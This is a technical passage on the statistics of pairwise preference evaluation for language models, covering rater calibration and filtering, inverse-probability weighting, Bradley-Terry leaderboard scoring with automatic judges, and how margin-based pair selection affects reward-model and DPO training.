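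Calibration pairs should look like the others, with the same kinds of prompt, similar lengths and the same formatting. Qiu and colleagues spread theirs through the session and kept the first and last pairs ordinary. Different raters should also get different calibration pairs where possible, in case they discuss them. Identical outputs are the hardest to hide, and a rater who is forced to choose between them may think the software has broken. The instructions can say that some pairs will contain identical outputs without saying which.

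Remembering an earlier answer makes raters look more consistent than they are. If a rater's true repeat consistency is 68% but the rater remembers and copies a quarter of the earlier answers, the measured figure will be

0.25 + 0.75 × 68% = 76%

The formula would then give an 86% chance of the usual answer instead of 80%. A gap of several days reduces this effect, but the people who return may be more diligent than those who don't, and tastes can change. A designer can repeat some pairs after a short gap and others after a long one. If consistency is much higher after 12 pairs than after three days, the short-gap figure is probably too high. Wu's experiment suggests that people often forget within moments which output they chose, although seeing both outputs again may remind them.

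### Removing careless raters but keeping dissenters

Some analysts estimate each rater's quality from the ordinary votes. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, present a model called BBQ, in which a rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin. (This q is a rater's quality, not the chance of a usual answer.) If p is the formula's chance that the better output wins, the rater chooses it with probability

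q × p + (1 − q) × 0.5

A rater with a quality of 0.8 will choose the worse output at least 10% of the time, however large the margin between the two outputs, so carelessness is easiest to detect on pairs where one output is clearly better.

The researchers tested BBQ on votes about 28 image-compression models. Some raters had passed checks of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and screen. The researchers repeatedly resampled the raters and counted how often each method's top model matched that of an official leaderboard.

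| Votes used | Model that ignores rater quality | BBQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unscreened subset | 24% | 61% |
| Screened subset | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Whole dataset | 75% | 99% |

Modelling quality clearly helps when some raters are poor, but adds little once screening has removed them. It also made almost no difference to the ranking as a whole. On the unscreened votes, the rank correlation with the leaderboard rose only from 0.837 to 0.843. BBQ needs several raters with many votes each before it can tell good raters from bad ones. (Two of the researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that offers such evaluations and paid for the image study.)

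The model does not measure care independently. It assigns high quality to raters who agree with the consensus, and the correlation between quality and agreement was 0.72 in the unfiltered data. A careful rater with unusual taste therefore loses influence just as a careless one does. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that people usually give their best judgement, and that many differences are plausible variation rather than error.

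Removing raters who disagree with the majority can change a result substantially. Suppose all raters agree on half the pairs, while on the other half 60% of raters always prefer model A and 40% always prefer model B. The raters who prefer B match the majority on only 50% of all pairs. A rule that drops anyone who matches the majority less than 60% of the time would remove all of them, and A's win rate on the disputed pairs would rise from 60% to 100%. Repeated pairs and pairs with a clear winner would have shown that these raters were perfectly consistent and attentive.

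Screening raters on repeat consistency can remove raters who were mostly just unlucky. With five repeats per rater, 19% of raters whose true consistency is 68% would match their earlier answer at most twice. Repeats are therefore better used to describe the pool of raters than to screen individuals.

Raters' consistency may also be linked to their opinions. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But someone who scores every prompt at 100 never gives two different scores, so the measure may partly reflect severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

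As with single votes, inattention is the safest reason to remove a rater, and the analyst should set the pass mark before looking at the results. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgements (16%) for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour. A study that excludes that many judgements should report its win rates both with and without them.

None of these checks will catch raters who understand the question differently but apply their own reading consistently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria. If their interpretations differ, the remedy is to rewrite the instructions rather than change the pool of raters.

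## Weighting and reporting a selected sample

A study can show raters some kinds of pair more often than others and still estimate the win rate over its whole target population, as long as the analyst corrects for the selection. Take again the 1,000 prompts on which model A's true win rate is 58%. The models are even on 800 of them, and A wins 90% of votes on the other 200. Suppose the researchers collect 200 forced-choice votes, split equally between the two groups. If the votes come out as expected, A wins 50 of the 100 votes on the even prompts and 90 of the 100 on the others, for a raw win rate of 70%.

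This is too high because the clear prompts supply half the votes but make up only a fifth of the population. The study picked each clear prompt with probability 1/2 and each even prompt with probability 1/8. Inverse-probability weighting counts each vote in proportion to one divided by that probability, so a vote on a clear prompt counts twice and a vote on an even prompt counts eight times:

(8 × 50 + 2 × 90) / 1,000 = 58%

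The same weights also correct the agreement rate. Two raters agree on 50% of the even pairs and 82% of the clear ones, so agreement in this sample would be 66% before weighting and 56% after.

### Why the weights work

Let y be the result of the vote on a pair (1 if A wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A loses), and let π be the pair's sampling probability. If the study shows the pair, the pair adds y/π to the weighted total. If not, it adds nothing. Its average contribution is

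π × (y/π) + (1 − π) × 0 = y

On average, the weighted total equals the total the study would have got by showing raters every pair. Dividing it by the number of pairs in the target population gives an unbiased estimate of the win rate.

The weighted win rate is right on average regardless of why a pair had a high or low probability of being selected. If the researchers sorted the prompts with a poor metric and many of the "even" prompts were really one-sided, the win rate would only be less precise.

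When software draws each pair independently, the number of votes in each group varies by chance. With 110 even and 90 clear votes, the weights add up to 1,060, so dividing by 1,000 would give A an estimated win rate of 106% if it won every vote. Dividing by the total weight instead prevents this.

### The two conditions

The analyst has to know the probability of sampling each pair. These probabilities are obvious with a fixed split, but software that reacts to votes keeps changing them, so it has to record the probability in effect when it chose each pair. Chiang and colleagues use the probability for each vote to estimate win rates, because Arena's 2024 rule favoured the matchups that were most uncertain at the time. A researcher who picks interesting pairs by hand has no probabilities to record.

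Every pair also needs some chance of being shown to raters. A filter that removes all close pairs gives them a probability of zero, and weighting can't make up for the missing votes. If a study left out the 800 even prompts, its votes would show only that A wins 90% of the time on the other fifth of the prompts. A's overall win rate could be anything from 18%, if it lost every vote on the missing prompts, to 98%, if it won them all.

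Software that always picks the closest matchup breaks this condition too, since every other matchup has a probability of zero. Choosing some matchups at random fixes this. With ten models there are 45 matchups, so if 10% of choices are random, each matchup has at least a 0.2% chance of being chosen.

Very small probabilities meet the condition but make the estimate unstable. If only 10 of the 200 votes went to the even prompts, each of those votes would count 80 times, and reversing one of them would move A's win rate by 8 points.

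### How to split the votes

The precision of a weighted win rate depends on how the study divides its votes. Each group adds its squared share of the prompts, times the variance of a single vote, divided by its number of votes. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on even prompts and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on clear ones. With 100 votes in each group, the standard error is

√(0.8² × 0.25/100 + 0.2² × 0.09/100) = 0.040

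or 4.0 percentage points. A plain random sample of 200 prompts has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the equal split is only as precise as about 149 votes on random prompts.

The best split allocates votes to each group in proportion to its share of the prompts times the standard deviation of one vote. This product is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the even prompts and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for the clear ones, so 87% of the votes should go to the even group, which is larger and has noisier results.

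| Votes on even and clear prompts | Standard error of the overall win rate | 95% interval for clear prompts alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 and 100 | 4.0 points | ±5.9 points |
| About 160 and 40, from a plain random sample | 3.5 points | about ±9.3 points |
| Exactly 160 and 40 | 3.3 points | ±9.3 points |
| 174 and 26 | 3.3 points | ±11.5 points |

Fixing the split at 80 to 20, which matches the groups' true shares, gives nearly all of the gain over a random sample. Moving from there to the best split lowers the standard error by less than 0.1 points, so designers rarely need to calculate the best split exactly. The equal split can still be worthwhile if the study also needs a precise result for the clear prompts.

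### When even pairs end in ties

The advice changes if raters are allowed to call a tie and do so on every even pair. Those pairs then always score 0.5, so all the uncertainty comes from the clear prompts. The equal split now has a standard error of 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 for a plain random sample. The best plan is to collect nearly all the votes on clear prompts and a few on even ones, to check that raters do call them ties.

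However, this reversal requires a very high tie rate. Suppose the clear prompts produce no ties, and the non-tied votes on even prompts split equally between the models. If raters call a tie on 35% of even prompts, the best allocation gives those prompts 84% of the votes. At a tie rate of 90%, it gives them 68%. The clear prompts should get half the votes only when the tie rate reaches about 98%.

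Researchers can still record identical outputs as ties without a vote. Giving these pairs zero probability of being sampled doesn't bias the estimate, because their result is certain. If all 800 even prompts produced identical outputs, the study could use its 200 votes on the clear prompts and estimate the overall win rate with a standard error of 0.4 points. Pairs that a metric only predicts will tie still need some votes.

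### Weighting Bradley-Terry scores

Fitting Bradley-Terry scores means finding the scores that make the votes most probable. For each vote involving a model, y is 1 if the model wins and 0 if it loses, and p is the formula's predicted chance that it wins. As the model's score increases, the logarithm of the vote's probability changes at a rate of y − p. At the best scores, these differences add up to zero for every model, so each model's actual wins equal its predicted wins.

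Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's contribution by the sampling probability of its matchup. For every model, the fitted scores then satisfy

sum of (y − p)/π over the model's votes = 0

As with win rates, the weights make this equation match, on average, the equation for a study that showed every matchup equally often. Arena-Rank, LMArena's open-source package for computing its leaderboards, includes a reweighting feature for models with fewer votes.

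If the Bradley-Terry formula described the votes perfectly, the weights would be unnecessary, because every matchup would be consistent with the same scores. But when the formula is wrong, the fitted scores are a compromise between matchups, and the matchups with the most votes have the most influence.

Suppose A wins 60% of votes against B and 60% against C, while B wins 90% against C. No set of scores fits all three results, because the formula predicts from A's result against B and B's result against C that A will beat C 93% of the time. With equal numbers of votes on each matchup, the fitted scores put B ahead of A by 0.15, because B beats C so heavily. If the matchup between A and B gets ten times as many votes as each of the others, the scores put A ahead by 0.33. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more votes wouldn't make the two results agree. With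 inverse-probability weights and enough votes, B would be ahead by about 0.15 in both cases.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simulations of ten models. A reward model stood in for the raters and cast 10,000 votes per run. Software chose 10% of the matchups at random and the rest by one of four rules. The researchers checked how often a 90% confidence interval for the gap between two models contained the true gap. The table shows the worst result among the 45 pairs of models for each rule.

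| Rule for the other 90% of matchups | Unweighted votes | Weighted votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the top five models | 40% | 88% |
| Models with close scores more often | 50% | 87% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| The top 30% of models more often | 72% | 88% |

Arena's 2024 rule did no harm here because it spread the votes almost evenly. Under the top-five rule, a vote on a rarely shown matchup has to count more than 40 times as much as a vote on a matchup between two leaders, which widens the intervals.

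Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promises unbiased scores, but that promise can't hold for a matchup that has zero probability of being sampled. If the site retired one model before adding another, it has no votes comparing the two directly, so their comparison depends entirely on the Bradley-Terry formula and on opponents they have in common.

### Adding an automatic judge's votes

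An automatic judge can make a weighted estimate more precise without adding its own bias. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a cheap judge scores every pair and a more expensive rater votes on a sample of pairs selected with known probabilities. The analyst averages the judge's scores over all the pairs, then corrects that average using the weighted votes. If the judge gives model A a win rate of 66%, and the weighted votes show that it overrates A by 8 percentage points, the corrected win rate is 58%.

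Angelopoulos and colleagues also worked out how often to ask the rater. Let V be the variance of the votes, M the judge's average squared error in predicting them, and c the cost of a judge's score as a share of the cost of a vote. If every pair has the same chance of going to the rater, the best chance is

√(c × M / (V − M))

If M is nearly as large as V, the judge is no help and every pair should go to the rater. The study can improve on a constant chance of sending each pair to the rater by making that chance proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on the pair. This sends more of the difficult pairs to the rater.

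The possible savings depend heavily on how noisy the votes are. Take the earlier mix of pairs, with 50% at a margin of 0.5, 30% at 1 and 20% at 3, and assume that the two models are equally good overall. Even a judge that estimates every margin exactly can't predict the noise in single votes, so M is 0.186, compared with a V of 0.25. If a judge's score costs 1% as much as a vote, sending pairs to raters at the best constant rate, about one in six, cuts the total cost by only 17%. Varying the rate raises the saving to 21%. Raters then see 19% of the pairs at a margin of 0.5 but only 8% of those at a margin of 3.

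Angelopoulos and colleagues reported much larger savings on Chatbot Arena data. To estimate GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 with a typical error of 5 points, their method needed about 40% of the usual budget. But the expensive rater in this test was another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each of its verdicts was the majority of ten votes, which is much less noisy than one person's vote. The researchers had also trained the cheap judge to predict those verdicts and tuned the method on comparisons between other models. When they tuned it on the first 200 pairs instead, the improvement was smaller.

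PP-Rank, Sargent and colleagues' method, extends this approach to whole leaderboards whose software chooses matchups based on earlier votes. It adjusts how much it relies on the judge, and can do so separately for each matchup. If the judge is useless, it uses only the weighted votes, so given enough data, a bad judge can't make the scores less precise. In the simulations with ten models, PP-Rank reduced the average squared error of the scores by 36% and the width of the confidence intervals by 19% compared with weighted votes alone. Relying on the judge alone produced confidence intervals that, for at least one matchup, never contained the true gap.

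Sargent and colleagues also measured how often 10,000 votes were enough to identify the best model with confidence. They were enough in 38% of runs with random matchups and in 52% when the software favoured models that might still be the best. Adding the judge through PP-Rank raised the success rate to 74%.

A better judge also lets a study show expensive models less often. In a simulation of four models, with prices from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, PP-Rank reduced costs while keeping about the same precision:

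| Quality of the judge | Cost reduction |
| --- | --- |
| Knows the true chance of each result | 52.6% |
| Mostly accurate | 40.7% |
| Half accurate, half misleading | 14.3% |
| Mostly misleading | 2.0% |
| Uninformative about individual prompts | 0.2% |

These savings are in running the models, so they don't show how many fewer votes a study would need. The votes were also artificial, and no real judge knows the true chance of each result.

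Some random sampling has to continue unless the judge can reproduce every individual vote. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a matchup's sampling probability shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can keep the usual precision, where quadrupling the total number of votes halves the error. For example, if the probability were one divided by the number of votes so far, a million votes would include only about 14 on that matchup. The judge could predict more votes on it, but finding the judge's errors requires comparing its predictions with real votes. No judge will reproduce every vote, because raters don't reliably repeat even their own.

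The extra precision would be useful even on the largest leaderboards. In a snapshot of Arena's maths leaderboard from October 2026, Sargent and colleagues found that the top model's true rank could lie anywhere from 1 to 29. Arena calculates a model's worst possible rank by counting the other models whose confidence intervals reach above the bottom of its own, then adding one. This method is cautious, since two models can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap slightly. But the leading models are also close. On 22 November, Arena had 726,401 votes on 410 models in this category, and the leader was 7 points ahead of the runner-up, which corresponds to winning 51% of votes between them.

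### What a study should report

To redo the weighting or apply the results to a different mix of pairs, readers need to know:

- how the researchers chose the models, prompts and outputs, and how many pairs they removed before or after the votes
- the sampling probability of each pair, and the results both with and without weights
- the distribution of margins in the sample, with an estimate for the target population from randomly chosen pairs
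- which answers raters could give, how often they called a tie and how the analysis counted ties
- the win rate, the agreement between raters and any judge's agreement with them in each band of margins, with the number of pairs
- the results of the calibration set, including position bias, repeat consistency, and how many raters failed the clear pairs

Including or excluding ties can change the results even on a large leaderboard. The top model on one Arena leaderboard scored 1526 from 4,273 votes with ties included, and 1550 from 3,309 votes without them. Excluding ties also increased its lead over the tenth model from 29 points to 36.

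An entry from 12 May 2026 in LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* is a good example of explaining a change in selection. The site had begun turning 10% of its ordinary single-model chats into comparisons between two models, and it now counted those votes towards the rankings. The entry explains that these prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding, and that the site leaves out comparisons that users skip. It also reports biases towards the model on the left and towards models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat, and the site corrects for both when it fits the scores. The entry doesn't give the size of either bias or the share of comparisons skipped. The skipped comparisons probably include many close pairs, so leaving them out may have much the same effect as discarding ties.

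In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give readers enough information to correct for their selection. They collected 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources and had 21 automatic judges vote on them. They then looked closely at the 11,524 pairs that divided the judges most, where at least a third of the judges that named a winner chose the less popular output.

| Pairs | Number | Agreement between two judges |
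| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected for disagreement | 11,524 | 49.8% |
| Remaining | 38,489 | 81.1% |
| All | 50,013 | 74.0% |

The paper states that the low agreement on the selected pairs is expected because of how the researchers chose them. The selection rule almost determines the figure. If all 21 judges name a winner and 7 to 10 of them are in the minority, agreement must be between 47.6% and 53.3%.

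Cao and colleagues report the size of both groups, so a reader can weight the two agreement rates by group share to recover the overall rate of about 74%. They also report screening the whole collection beforehand, using the votes that one of the judges, Qwen3.5-27B, gave consistently in both orders. The 74% therefore describes the screened collection, and agreement on the original sources could differ.

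## Choosing pairs when the votes will train a reward model

A reward model is meant to predict votes on new outputs, so the best training pairs are the ones it can learn most from. These pairs don't have to resemble the target population and may be rare in ordinary use. An unweighted win rate computed from them could therefore be badly wrong even if the reward model is good.

If a reward model can represent raters' preferences exactly, choosing pairs before the vote doesn't bias what it learns. Real reward models only approximate those preferences, so they need some ordinary pairs too. Choosing pairs based on how raters voted is riskier, because keeping only the pairs where two raters agree doubles the apparent margin between the outputs.

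Different researchers have recommended small, moderate and large margins. Most of them used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred output relative to that of the rejected one.

### How much one vote can teach

Suppose quality depends only on the number of correct facts, and each fact adds w to an output's quality. If two outputs differ by x facts, their margin is d = w × x. The reward model has to learn w, and one vote gives this much Fisher information about it:

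p(1 − p) × x²

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the outputs are evenly matched, while x² grows as they become more different. Since x = d/w, the product is proportional to p(1 − p) × d², which peaks at a margin d of about 2.4.

| Margin d | Chance that the better output wins | Information about w, as a share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% |
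| 2 | 88% | 96% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 98% | 64% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 20% |

If each fact adds 0.8 to quality, the most informative pairs differ by three facts, a quality margin of 2.4. Votes on a pair with equal numbers of facts don't help estimate what a fact is worth, and a pair with a very large difference has a predictable winner. Any margin from about 1.1 to 4.5 gives at least half the maximum information. When researchers are ranking models instead, close matchups are the most informative, because the unknown quantity is the margin itself.

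Real outputs differ in many features, so a small margin doesn't always mean a small difference. Suppose one output has more correct facts, the other is better organised, and the two advantages cancel out. The margin is zero, but the vote is very informative about how raters weigh accuracy against organisation. Two nearly identical outputs also have a margin of about zero, but a vote on them provides almost no information for training the reward model. A rule that selects pairs with small margins could pick either kind.

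### Selecting pairs by Fisher information

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) turns this calculation into a selection method. A reward model usually ends with a layer that multiplies a list of numbers by weights and adds up the results. The method treats those numbers as the features and calculates how much information each candidate pair would give about the weights, using the current reward model to estimate p. It then looks for the batch of pairs that gives the most information about all the weights together, measured by the determinant of the combined information matrix. A hundred similar pairs score poorly on this measure because they all give information about the same few weights.

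The researchers compared eight selection methods, using prompts from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness and outputs from three small language models. In each round, they used the method being tested to pick 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, then retrained the reward model. The Fisher-information method and a variant that accounts for earlier votes gave the best and most stable results. Both did better than choosing the pairs with predicted results closest to 50/50 or the pairs with the largest predicted margins. Smaller batches, with more frequent retraining, worked better.

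An existing reward model supplied all the labels, so the study doesn't show how many human votes the method would save. Every method improved when it could compare outputs from different prompts. A reward model can score any two outputs, but a rater may find it hard to say whether a poem is better than a tax calculation.

Liu and colleagues point out that researchers haven't fully studied how well such approximations work for deep networks. They also describe methods that choose the rater along with the pair. Since a rater's reliability multiplies the margin, the single-feature peak falls at 1.2 instead of 2.4 for a rater with a reliability of 2. Researchers who know how reliable their raters are could send closer pairs to the more reliable ones.

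Researchers can also test a selection method by the outputs that the resulting reward model picks. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), the trained reward model chose the best of eight outputs for each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models then scored its choices, so this test didn't involve raters either.

### When small predicted margins worked best

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, got their best results from the pairs with the smallest predicted margins. For each of 20,000 prompts, they sampled eight outputs from a Llama-3-8B model that had already been through one round of DPO. To predict a pair's margin, they compared how much that earlier training had changed the probability of each output. An automatic judge called PairRM then labelled the selected pairs for another round of DPO.

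Pairs with small predicted margins worked better for training than random pairs, which worked better than pairs with large predicted margins. This held for choosing one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt and for choosing among prompts. Removing the 5,000 pairs with the largest predicted margins and training on the other 15,000 gave a better model than training on all 20,000.

However, the predictions were poor, matching PairRM's choice on about 55% of pairs with small predicted margins and 61% to 63% of pairs with large ones. A small predicted margin therefore often meant that the model couldn't yet predict the pair, even though its real margin could be large. The study is better evidence for choosing pairs that the current model can't predict than for choosing close pairs.

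Close pairs also cost more to label reliably when people vote, because single votes on them are noisy. An automatic judge's labels can be much more consistent. Yang and colleagues also assumed that every label costs the same, though they acknowledge that some pairs are harder to judge.

### When large predicted margins worked best

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with human votes. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's preference data and used it to predict the margin of every pair. They kept the pairs with the largest predicted margins, trained a new reward model on them, and used that second model to train a language model. GPT-4 compared the language model's outputs with the ones raters had preferred in the test data.

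| Language model | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, random subset | Win rate, largest predicted margins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8%, with 60% of pairs |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0%, with 50% of pairs |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9%, with 40% of pairs |

The table gives the best result from several subset sizes, which overstates how well both kinds of subset perform. With Mistral, a random subset beat the full data by 4.5 points, so some of the differences probably come from chance variation between training runs. But large-margin subsets beat random ones by 6 to 9 points for all three models. In a similar test with DPO, large-margin subsets raised the win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%.

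The filter may have worked mainly by removing unreliable votes. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs again, 12 times each. It agreed with the original vote 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest predicted margins, and less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest.

Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They calculate the gap between the training loss from single votes and the loss that the true vote probabilities would give, and conclude that larger margins reduce it. When every pair has the same margin d, their formula for the squared gap becomes (1 − p)² × d². This is zero at d = 0 and rises until d is about 1.3 before falling, so it doesn't justify removing the closest pairs. The formula also measures only how noisy the training loss is, not how much the reward model can learn from a pair.

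### When moderate margins worked best

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found that moderate margins worked best. Llama-3.1-70B scored outputs from 17 models on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers used 30,000 pairs at a time to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. Averaged over several benchmarks, pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points beat pairs with a gap of 1 point by 1.3 points and pairs with a gap of at least 4 by 5.4 points. (These gaps are on the judge's scale, so their closeness to the theoretical peak of 2.4 is a coincidence.)

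The quality of the outputs mattered more than the gap between them. With the mix of gaps held constant, training on pairs whose preferred output scored at least 8 gave results 9.4 points better than training on pairs whose preferred output scored 6 or less. This may apply mainly to DPO, which uses the preferred output partly as an example of what to write. A reward model learns only from the difference between two outputs, although its training data still needs to include outputs like the ones it will score.

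Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested margins more finely. They sampled 200 outputs per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and picked seven positions in the distribution of scores. Seven positions make 21 kinds of pair, and they trained each of four language models separately on each kind. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, for models trained on pairs whose preferred output was the highest-scoring of the 200.

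| Rejected output | Llama-3 base | Llama-3 Instruct | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| 1 below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| At the mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 above | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

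All four models did best when the rejected output was two standard deviations below the mean. For the Llama models, though, rejected outputs between that point and the mean worked nearly as well. The clearest lesson is to avoid pairing two excellent outputs.

Using the worst output produced the lowest training loss but a weaker model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as possible overfitting. On a bell curve, the worst of 200 outputs would be only about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. The large drop for Llama-3 Instruct therefore suggests that the worst outputs may be a different kind of text, such as garbled text.

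When a study can't generate 200 samples, Xiao and colleagues suggest using the worst of five random samples as the rejected output, instead of the one two standard deviations below the mean. On a bell curve, the worst of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the substitute probably works because the rejected output's exact position matters little.

### Differences in text and differences in quality

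In *REAL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) selected pairs by how different the two outputs were in meaning, without using a margin. They split Anthropic's human-labelled pairs into a more similar half and a less similar half, then used DPO to train three small models on each half. GPT-4 then compared the trained models with their starting versions.

The less similar half beat a random half in all six tests, three on helpfulness and three on harmlessness, by 1 to 5 percentage points. The paper gives a margin of error of 0.74 points. But each test used only 100 prompts, so the standard error was up to 4.5 points and the 90% margin of error up to about 7. No single result is convincing, but six results in the same direction are some evidence of a small benefit.

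Zhang and colleagues also report needing 28% to 65% less labelling, but they calculated this from the gaps between the trained models' rewards, which can grow without the outputs getting better. As in Lin and colleagues' study, part of the benefit may come from cleaner labels, since GPT-4 agreed with the original votes more often on dissimilar pairs.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, recommend nearly the reverse, a large gap in quality between outputs that are otherwise similar. Their measure is roughly

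(p − 0.5) / (edits + difference in log-probability + 1)

where p is the chance that the better output wins according to ArmoRM, "edits" counts the token changes needed to turn one output into the other, and the log-probabilities come from the model before training. The idea is that every irrelevant difference gives the model something else to learn by mistake.

Across datasets built in different ways, this measure had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement after DPO. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward gap alone, −0.51 for the number of edits and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability. Choosing pairs by this measure also gave better results than the usual ways of pairing outputs.

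The two recommendations are less contradictory than they look. Zhang and colleagues didn't control for quality, so their dissimilar pairs may have had larger quality margins and therefore more reliable votes. Huang and Goyal measured the margin directly, so they could penalise other differences. A designer without a good estimate of the margin can't easily follow their advice, because similar outputs are usually close in quality.

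### What the studies mix together

The studies differ in whose labels they used, what they trained and when they selected the pairs.

| Study | Labels | Trained on them | Selection | Best pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | Automatic judge | Language model, by DPO | Before labelling | Small predicted margins |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward model | Reward model | Before labelling | Most Fisher information |
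| Lin and colleagues | People | Reward model, or language model by DPO | After labelling | Large predicted margins |
| Zhang and colleagues | People | Language model, by DPO | Labels existed but weren't used to select | Dissimilar outputs |
| He and colleagues | Language model | Language model, by DPO | After scoring | Moderate gaps, high quality |
| Xiao and colleagues | Reward model | Language model, by DPO | After scoring | Excellent against fairly poor |
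| Huang and Goyal | Reward model | Language model, by DPO | After scoring | Large gap, similar text |

Only two of the seven used human votes, and only Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on them. Even there, GPT-4 judged the final result. (Zhang and colleagues also tested pairs of Reddit comments, with scores from users' upvotes and downvotes, but those users hadn't compared the comments side by side.)

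Lin and colleagues' filter needed a reward model trained on all the votes, so it can clean existing data but saved no rater time. A team deciding which pairs to show raters needs a rule it can apply before they vote, and so far the evidence for such rules comes mostly from automatic labels.

The theory can explain some of the disagreement. In Xiao and colleagues' study, very close pairs did badly and extreme pairs did worse than moderate ones, as the single-feature calculation predicts. Yang and colleagues' result fits if the pairs with small margins predicted by their model often had large differences in features. But the theory assumes that votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and careless votes or a poorly fitting reward model could make the best margin larger or smaller.

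### What far pairs leave unlearned

A reward model learns very little from some pairs whose outputs have very different scores. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) ranks the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, by the difference in their scores. In one of the pairs with the largest difference, one output explains that hyenas are animals and so have no chloroplasts, while the other says they have about 100. A reward model that can already tell these outputs apart gains almost nothing from another vote on them.

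Far pairs also fail to separate features that occur together. Suppose the better output in every training pair has three more correct facts and 100 more words, and raters prefer it 92% of the time. A reward model that adds 0.8 for each correct fact and nothing for length fits these votes perfectly, and so does one that adds 0.024 for each word and nothing for facts. The two models make opposite predictions when a short, accurate output is paired with a long, inaccurate one, and only votes on pairs like that can show which model is right.

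Huang and Goyal's results show that such shortcuts can make the trained model worse. They paired outputs from Gemma-2-9B with outputs from the weaker Mistral-7B. When ArmoRM labelled the pairs, it scored Gemma's output higher about 70% of the time, and training on those labels raised a small Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.2% to 20.0%. When they instead marked Gemma's output as better in every pair, training lowered the win rate to 10.3%. Wrong labels probably caused some of the drop, but the trained model also copied features of Gemma's style, such as its emojis.

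He and colleagues saw a similar effect when all the preferred outputs came from the model they were training and all the rejected ones came from other models. The average score was 23.4 in that setup, 15.9 with the roles reversed, and 29.4 when either side could win. A team that pairs a strong model with a weak one should therefore let raters judge every pair and include prompts on which the weaker model wins.

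Lin and colleagues' study provides the most direct evidence from human votes. Performance generally fell when they kept less than 50% to 60% of the pairs, which they suspect happened because the reward model had learned an oversimplified preference. However, OpenLLaMA-3B did best with 40%, the smallest share they tried.

Their reward models also became more confident without becoming more accurate. As the researchers removed pairs with small predicted margins, accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, but "calibrated accuracy" rose. This is the average probability that the reward model gave to the output raters had chosen, and it can rise through confidence alone. For example, a reward model that is right 70% of the time has a calibrated accuracy of 58% if it is always 70% sure, and 66% if it is overconfident and always 90% sure.

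Researchers could test what a reward model fails to learn from far pairs by training one model on far pairs and another on a mixture, using the same number of human votes for each. They would then compare the two models' accuracy on new pairs within each range of margins. The test pairs should include a random sample, however the training pairs were chosen.

### Labels for strength and ties

An ordinary vote doesn't record how much better the winner was. The usual training loss for a pair is −log(p), where p is the probability the reward model gives to the preferred output. This loss keeps falling as the gap between the two outputs' scores grows, so training pushes the scores apart even if the rater could barely choose between the outputs. Contradictory votes on similar pairs counteract this, but a large model can memorise individual pairs, and then the votes don't offset each other.

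Strength labels can set a limit. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, include the size of the quality difference in the training objective, because "better" and "worse" alone don't capture it. One simple way to do this is to give each pair a target probability q and use the loss

−q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

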